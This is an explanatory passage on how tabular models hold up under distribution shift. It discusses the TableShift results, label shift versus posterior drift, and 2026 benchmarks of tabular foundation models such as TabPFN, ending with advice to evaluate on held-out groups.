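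TableShift may be too mild a test for methods that look for stable relations. Salaudeen and colleagues (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, show that benchmarks in which unstable correlations reverse do not have a strong positive link between accuracy on old data and accuracy on new data. TableShift does have this link, so it probably contains few of the reversals that dropping an input would protect against.

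### Was label shift to blame?

Gardner and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy correlated at about 0.7 with the change in the share of "yes" outcomes, but had no clear link with their measures of covariate shift or posterior drift. This seems to contradict WhyShift, where posterior drift was usually the larger cause.

But a changed share of "yes" does not prove label shift, because posterior drift can also change it. If every applicant's probability of repaying falls from 0.9 to 0.4, for example, the share who repay falls just as much. The correlation is also based on only 15 tasks, four of which had much larger changes in the share than the rest. Methods designed for label shift did not remove the losses, and often reduced accuracy on both old and new data.

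### Benchmarks from 2026

Newer models have not changed the main result. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine foundation models, including several versions of TabPFN, on three TableShift tasks. AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, and models that did better on old data again tended to do better on new data. Loza and colleagues write that every model got worse on every task, but also report that some improved slightly.

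One of the three tasks concerns home equity loans, on which TableShift's baseline had lost 22.6 points of accuracy. The drop in AUC was much smaller, which suggests that the shift affected the ranking of borrowers less than the cut-off between "yes" and "no", although the two papers used different models.

*Beyond IID* (2026) is broader, comparing 11 models on 142 datasets, many with test data from later periods or new groups such as unseen hospitals. Foundation models were competitive on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but tuned tree models and ordinary neural networks did better on larger tables and on new groups. Foundation models had no significant disadvantage on later periods once the analysis accounted for table size. The benchmark includes no DRO or invariance methods, so it can't show whether those methods have improved since TableShift.

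It does show that the test method matters when choosing a model. On two datasets with groups, the models ranked in a substantially different order under random test splits than under splits that held out whole groups. An analyst who expects to use a model in new hospitals should therefore compare candidates on hospitals left out of training.
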